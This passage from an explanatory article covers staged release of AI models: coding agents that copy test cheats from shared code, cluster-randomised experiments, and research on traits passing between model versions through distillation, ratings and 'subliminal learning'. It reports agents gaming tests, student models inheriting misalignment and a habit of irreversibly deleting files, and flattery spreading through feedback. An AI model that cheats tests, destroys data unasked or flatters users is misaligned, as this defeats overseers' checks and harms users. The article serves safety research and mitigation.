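Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, tested a more ordinary setting, in which one agent at a time repaired a small program. Some copies of the program already contained a cheat, with a comment saying it had been approved. In 200 runs of Claude Code, no agent copied it. Mawer attributes the difference from Vaid's results to what each system accepts, but the choice of Claude models could explain it equally well. The agents also left the existing cheat in place in all 80 runs where the code contained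 it.

Vaid did not test a staged release. Every agent in a network ran the same model, so no conservative agents worked beside experimental ones. The results still suggest that mixing them could be dangerous. Suppose 5% of a company's coding agents run an experimental model that always cheats on such a problem, and each conservative agent reads the work of six others. About 26% of the conservative agents would see at least one of the experimental model's cheats (1 − 0.95⁶). If the conservative agents reacted like those in Vaid's networks, their overall cheating rate would rise from 2% to about 13%, even before they influenced one another. If 25% of agents ran the experimental model, 82% of the conservative agents would see a cheat, and their overall rate would be about 37%.

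If stable agents picked up the candidate's cheats from shared code, a 5% canary would no longer confine the fault to 5% of the work. The stable version would also look worse than it is, making the candidate look better by comparison. Rolling back the candidate would leave its cheats in the shared code, where stable agents could keep reading them.

### Keeping the versions apart

For coding agents, the simplest remedy is to give each version its own copy of the files. Where agents have to share, Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings arrive before anything is accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record.

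For people, the usual remedy is to assign whole groups that interact, such as companies, schools or circles of friends, to one version. Colleagues then share documents only with others on the same version. Ugander and colleagues developed this approach for social networks, where software divides the network into clusters of closely connected people and randomly assigns each cluster a version.

The cost is precision, because people in one company resemble each other and each extra colleague adds less information than a stranger would. With m people in each company, the test needs more users by a factor of

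D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how alike colleagues are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). Detecting a one-point change in the thumbs-up rate took 39,200 users per group when chance assigned them one by one. With companies of 100 people and ρ = 0.05, D is 5.95, so the same test needs about 233,000 users per group, in more than 2,300 companies.

Larger clusters contain more of the interference but leave fewer units to compare. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) explains that putting everyone in one cluster removes all interference between clusters but leaves nothing to compare, while assigning people individually gives good precision but the most bias. It found that clusters of unequal size usually give a better compromise. Fatemi and Zheleva (2020), in *Minimizing Interference and Selection Bias in Network Experiment Design*, point out that the two sets of clusters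 may also contain different kinds of people. If chance gives the warmer assistant to three hospitals and the curt one to three banks, any difference in results may come from the workplaces rather than the assistants' warmth. They propose matching similar clusters before assigning them.

Few clusters are completely sealed, since employees also write to customers and suppliers. One option is to analyse only people whose contacts all have the same version. *Journey to the Centre of Cluster* (2026) notes that people in the interior of a cluster always meet this condition. But they may differ from people at its edge, such as sales staff, and the engineers would then have to reweight again. The engineers could instead give the candidate to 5% of staff in some companies and 50% in others. If the stable version's users do worse where more of their colleagues have the candidate, the engineers have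 measured the interference directly and can estimate what would happen at 100%.

If the company keeps a small *holdout group* on the old version after full release to trace slow harms, it can also use the group to check for changes that are harmless individually but harmful together. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis reports that Facebook has kept people out of its experiments to measure the experiments' combined effect, and that one such group made it possible to study the effect of advertising over nine years. A holdout group is less useful for measuring harms that spread, because its members would still read the emails, reviews and code that everyone else's assistant had helped to write, and so would share some of the harm.

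## Whether unwanted traits pass from the experimental version to the conservative one

Suppose the company keeps the curt assistant as its stable version because the warmer one agreed with too many false beliefs during its trial. But the warmer assistant also often asked worried users what they had already tried, and its advice then suited them better. The engineers want the curt assistant to ask that question too, without starting to agree with false beliefs.

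### Six ways to carry over a lesson

The table lists the engineers' options from the least direct to the most direct.

| Route | In the example | What else may come with it |
|---|---|---|
| Written finding | A note that asking about earlier attempts helps | The engineers' own mistakes, but nothing from the model |
| New test | A grader that checks whether the assistant asks | The grader's blind spots; a later model may ask needless questions to pass |
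| Prompt change | A new line in the curt assistant's system prompt | Side effects on other replies |
| User feedback | Training on ratings of the warm assistant's replies | Whatever else users liked, including flattery |
| Training on outputs | Training the curt assistant on the warm one's replies | Visible habits, and sometimes traits that nobody can see in the text |
| Copying weights | Blending the two assistants' weights | Part of everything the candidate learned |

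Findings, tests and prompt lines don't change the model's weights, so the engineers can easily withdraw them. A prompt line can still make a model perform worse. Anthropic found that a line limiting the length of Claude's answers lowered its score on one evaluation by 3%.

Copying weights gives the engineers the least control. A simple blend is

new weights = stable + λ × (candidate − stable)

With λ = 0.5, the curt assistant gets half of every change that training made to the warm one. Together, those changes produce the useful question, the affection and the false agreement, and the engineers cannot reliably separate them.

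Experiments since 2025 have shown that a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up a trait even when nothing in the text reveals it. Reading the replies and deleting the bad ones before training may therefore not keep the trait from passing.

### Subliminal learning

In distillation, the model that supplies the outputs is the *teacher* and the model that learns from them is the *student*. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave this hidden transfer its name. Their main experiment had five steps:

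1. They took a language model and told it in a system prompt that it loved owls. This was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. Software discarded every reply that was not a plain list of numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. This was the student.
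5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

To check whether training on numbers could by itself change which animal a model names, the researchers trained a control student on lists from the original model, which had no instruction to love anything. They repeated the experiment with other animals and with trees. With GPT-4.1, students named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control students, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

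Harmful behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. A student became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's numbers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on written reasoning about mathematics problems had the same effect, even after a filter had kept only correct and harmless examples. The researchers could not find the traits by reading the data, and language models could not detect them reliably.

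The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different models. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights. A lab's stable and candidate versions usually share a starting point too.

### Why a shared starting point matters

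Cloud and colleagues proved that one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, provided that both began with the same weights. A simplified version of the argument goes like this:

1. Teacher and student start with the same weights. Training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount, Δ.
2. For an input x, this changes the teacher's output by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) records how much each output responds to each weight.
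3. The student takes a training step of size η to bring its output closer to the teacher's. The step changes its weights by η J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ.
4. Multiplying that step by Δ shows whether it points the same way as the teacher's change:

Δ · step = η |J(x)Δ|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input is about.

For example, a model with two weights, a and b, might answer ax + by. The teacher and student both start with a = 0 and b = 0, and training moves the teacher to a = 1 and b = 2. The student is trained only on the teacher's answer to x = 1, y = 1, which is 3. One training step of size 0.1 raises both of the student's weights to 0.3. Its answer to x = 0, y = 1, an input it was not trained on, therefore rises from 0 to 0.3, towards the teacher's answer of 2.

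The theorem does not guarantee that every trait will transfer. If training had moved the teacher's b to −0.5 instead, the same lesson would have raised the student's b to 0.05, away from the teacher's value, even as the student's weights as a whole moved closer to the teacher's. The proof also covers only one small training step, while real training takes thousands.

If the engineers made the warm assistant by fine-tuning the curt one, the curt assistant is the shared starting point, and training it on the warm assistant's replies is the situation the theorem describes.

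### Harmful habits in agents and everyday conversations

A preference for owls is a simple trait, and few companies train models on lists of numbers. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested a case closer to real work. The researchers trained a Llama model to delete files and accounts even when less destructive options were available, then had it plan harmless tasks such as writing reports. They discarded any plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns for words like "remove" and "erase".

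A student trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of this rise came from the short style of the teacher's plans, which taught the student to act at once. A control student, trained on equally short plans from a teacher that preferred reversible actions, chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of the tasks.

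The researchers then let the agents investigate before acting, in a test environment where their actions took effect. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the original model. But the results depended heavily on chance. In the single-action test, three training runs that differed only in random seed gave rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%.

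Adding a language model as a stricter check did not stop the habit from being passed on. The model checked 1,200 already filtered plans and removed one. Dang and colleagues could not find what carried the habit. The earlier filter had removed up to 84% of the teacher's plans, so the selection of remaining tasks might itself have been a signal. But larger models also passed on the habit, even though that filter kept most of their plans.

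Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared three ways of training a student. They first made Llama 3.1 8B give harmful medical or sports answers and used it as the teacher. The students, fresh copies of the original model, then learned from harmless prompts on many subjects:

| Training method | Student's harmful answers, varied prompts | Student's harmful answers, mathematics prompts |
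|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's replies | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Writing its own replies while the teacher scores each token | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The original model's rate was 6.7% and the teacher's was 83.3%. The bottom row is the most surprising, because the student never trained on any text the teacher wrote. With another model, the researchers removed harmful replies before each training step, and the student still became about as misaligned.

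The teacher also had more influence than the text on which kind of harm the student learned. When the teacher was a model that gave harmful medical tutoring and the replies came from a model misaligned on sports summaries, 61.5% of the student's medical tutoring answers were harmful. When the two models swapped roles, the figure was 5.0%. These teachers were far worse than any candidate a lab would knowingly use, so the results show that transfer is possible, but not how much to expect from a mildly flawed model.

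### The dispute over how general the effect is

Many of these experiments used LoRA, which keeps the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For each table of weights W₀, the new table is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two thin tables, α sets the size of the correction, and the *rank* r is how thin the tables are. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

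Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on LoRA. They trained student models on 10,000 lists of numbers at different ranks. A love of cats transferred best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64, but neither transferred when training could change every weight. The system prompt also affected transfer, with one student mentioning wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the prompt used in training but only 12.9% with no system prompt.

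Lawrence Feng replied in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026) that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, or size of training step, at every rank. When Feng tuned the rate for each rank and used up to a million examples, the trait passed on at every rank and under full fine-tuning. With only 10,000 examples, full fine-tuning still did not pass on the trait at any learning rate, which is compatible with Nief's result. Repeating the same examples helped less than adding new ones. Nief's finding therefore seems to reflect the amount of data more than a basic limit.

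In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) questioned whether teacher and student need to share a starting point. They mostly used small models not yet trained to chat. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and their preference typically rose by 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, 19% of students exceeded every control student, and the typical rise was 0.8 points.

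Traits could therefore transfer without a shared starting point, but transfer was much stronger with one. That advantage was no longer consistent when the student wrote its own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities. Some of the strongest transfer between different models came after long training that had damaged the student's general use of language.

The student can also pick up a trait other than the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured 30 traits at a time. A teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait rose more than the teacher's.

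These set-ups lead to different predictions for a lab that trains its stable version on a candidate's outputs:

| Work | Starting point | Training | Prediction for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Same model | 10,000 examples; LoRA and full fine-tuning | Little transfer if the lab retrains all the weights on a modest amount of data |
| Feng | Same model | Up to a million examples; both methods | Transfer under either method, given enough varied data |
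| Tang and colleagues | Same, related and unrelated models | Copied numbers, or the teacher's probabilities | Most transfer between versions of one model when copying text, and some from other models |
| Zhao and Zhong | Same model | Mostly 10,000 examples; LoRA | A related trait may appear, which a test for the original one would miss |

A large lab can easily collect a million replies from a candidate, so Feng's conditions are more relevant to it than Nief's. But a lab cannot tell in advance which traits will transfer. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) raised the share of a Qwen model's answers that named Donald Trump from about 0.06% to 78%. Yet number lists from teacher models that favored elephants, dogs or tigers made the same model less likely to name those animals, and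 a Ministral model hardly changed.

### How ratings carry flattery forward

User feedback is a more ordinary way for traits to pass between versions. A reward based on thumbs-up ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. If a flattering version's ratings stay in the training data, they can also influence later versions.

Suppose 40% of the warm assistant's rated replies contain needless praise. Users give a thumbs-up to 60% of those and to 50% of the rest. Among the replies with a thumbs-up, the share containing praise is

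(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 44%

The curt assistant praises users in 5% of its replies. If the engineers train it to imitate the warm assistant's well-rated replies, and it learns to do so perfectly, that share rises to 44%. Training it on its own well-rated replies would raise the share to only about 6%. Most of the increase therefore comes from using the warm assistant's replies, not from selecting the well-rated ones.

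The ratings still matter if the company repeats the process. Each round multiplies the odds of praise by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. After five more rounds, two-thirds of the replies would contain praise, even though users' preference for it had not changed.

Choosing which feedback to keep can also pass on a trait. Feng reproduced an experiment with ordinary pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected. A model scored each pair by how much an instruction to love owls strengthened its preference for the chosen reply. Training on the top 5% made another model mention owls more often. Feng selected these pairs deliberately, so accidental transfer would probably be weaker. Even so, the engineers should not let the warm assistant decide which ratings to train on.

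### How the goblins spread

When OpenAI investigated ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, it confirmed that a habit can spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward for the "Nerdy" personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy system prompt, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it.

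OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could then have strengthened the habit. Training rewarded playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins. The model wrote more answers like them, and some of its answers became examples for further training. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, as well as unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

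The published figures do not separate the effect of reused answers on the spread from the reward's direct effect on the model. This was not subliminal learning, because anyone could have found the trait by searching the data for "goblin". OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training examples with creature words. Flattery would be much harder to filter out because no single word identifies it.

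### Safeguards for the stable version

The engineers' safest choice is to carry over the finding and the test, but not the warm assistant's replies. They could tell the curt assistant in its system prompt to ask what users have already tried. To build this into the weights, they could train the curt assistant on replies it wrote while following that instruction. Those replies would still carry any side effects of the instruction, but not the warm assistant's other traits.

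The evidence for this is indirect but encouraging. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, students trained on the original model's numbers did not pick up the planted trait. Askin and colleagues also found that a well-behaved teacher could repair a misaligned student. All three training methods brought the student's harmful answers back close to the original model's level. The researchers had only recently added the misalignment by fine-tuning, so the repair might not work for a trait that developed over long training.

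If the stable version has already absorbed an unwanted trait, the engineers have to retrain it from a clean checkpoint and leave out every reply and rating labelled as the warm assistant's. A clean checkpoint alone is not enough, since the students in the owl experiments all started clean and acquired the trait from their data. The Nature version of that work, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud et al., 2026), likewise recommends that safety checks examine where models and data came from.

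Using an unrelated model as the teacher should reduce the risk, though Tang's results show that some may remain. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects, as real users' questions do.

If the engineers have to train on the warm assistant's replies, they can limit how far the student moves at the start. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, call their method *liminal training*. It minimises

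imitation error + λ × KL(original model, student)

where KL measures how far the student's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. The penalty λ stays at 1 for the first third of training and then falls steadily to zero.

On mathematics problems, ordinary training raised the average probability that students would name the teacher's favourite animal by 3.32 percentage points. Liminal training cut the rise to 0.85 points. Students' mathematics scores improved by 22.2 points instead of 23.0, although one Llama model's gain was 7.3 points smaller. Applying the penalty only late in training worked less well, and rewording the prompts or freezing some of the model's layers was less reliable.

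The method might suppress the lesson the engineers want. In another experiment, the teacher reasoned in French, and liminal training kept the student answering English questions in English. The researchers intended this, but it means the penalty can suppress a change of style, and the lesson here, asking worried users a question, is partly a matter of style.

Whatever method the engineers choose, they should compare the retrained assistant with the old stable version before release. Standard benchmarks are a poor guide, since the student that had learned to delete things scored about as well as the original model on general knowledge and mathematics. It also usually obeyed explicit orders not to delete anything, but the habit appeared when the instructions left the choice open, so the tests should include such cases. Engineers should run the tests with both the training system prompt and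 the live one, because Nief and colleagues found that a different prompt could hide a trait.

Measuring the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal a change before it affects the replies. In one of Feng's training runs, the probability of "cat" rose steadily for a thousand steps while the model almost never named cats as its favourite. Zhao and Zhong's results suggest also testing for related traits, such as excessive praise when the original concern is agreement with false beliefs. Researchers can use model diffing to look for changes that nobody thought to test for.

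The engineers could also use a control, as the researchers did. They would train one copy of the curt assistant on the warm assistant's replies and another on the curt assistant's own replies to the same prompts. If both copies start agreeing with more false beliefs, the training process is probably the cause. If only the copy trained on the warm replies does so, and repeated runs give the same result, the trait probably came from the warm assistant.
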